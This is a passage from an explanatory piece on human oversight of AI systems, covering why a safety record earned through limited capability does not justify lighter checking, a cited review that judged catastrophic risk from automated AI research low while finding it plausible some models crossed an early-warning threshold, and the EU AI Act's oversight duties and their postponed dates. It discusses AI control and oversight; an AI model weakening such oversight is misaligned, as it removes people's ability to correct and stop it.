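Why a model has a good record matters when a company decides how much to check the next one. If the workshop assistant has never signed a ruinous contract because it has no authority to sign contracts, its record doesn't justify giving it that authority. Similarly, safety that comes from limited ability may disappear as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a much larger amount of private data, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It also found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

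### Oversight that the law requires

For some uses, European law requires human oversight however well a system performs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

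Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its purpose, so software that ranks job applicants generally does, while an assistant that orders bolts does not. Neither article exempts a system for being accurate, so an employer would need an overseer even if nobody had ever found a mistake in the rankings. The Act allows oversight to vary with the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, and it doesn't generally require a person to read every output. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

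These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They are now due to apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.
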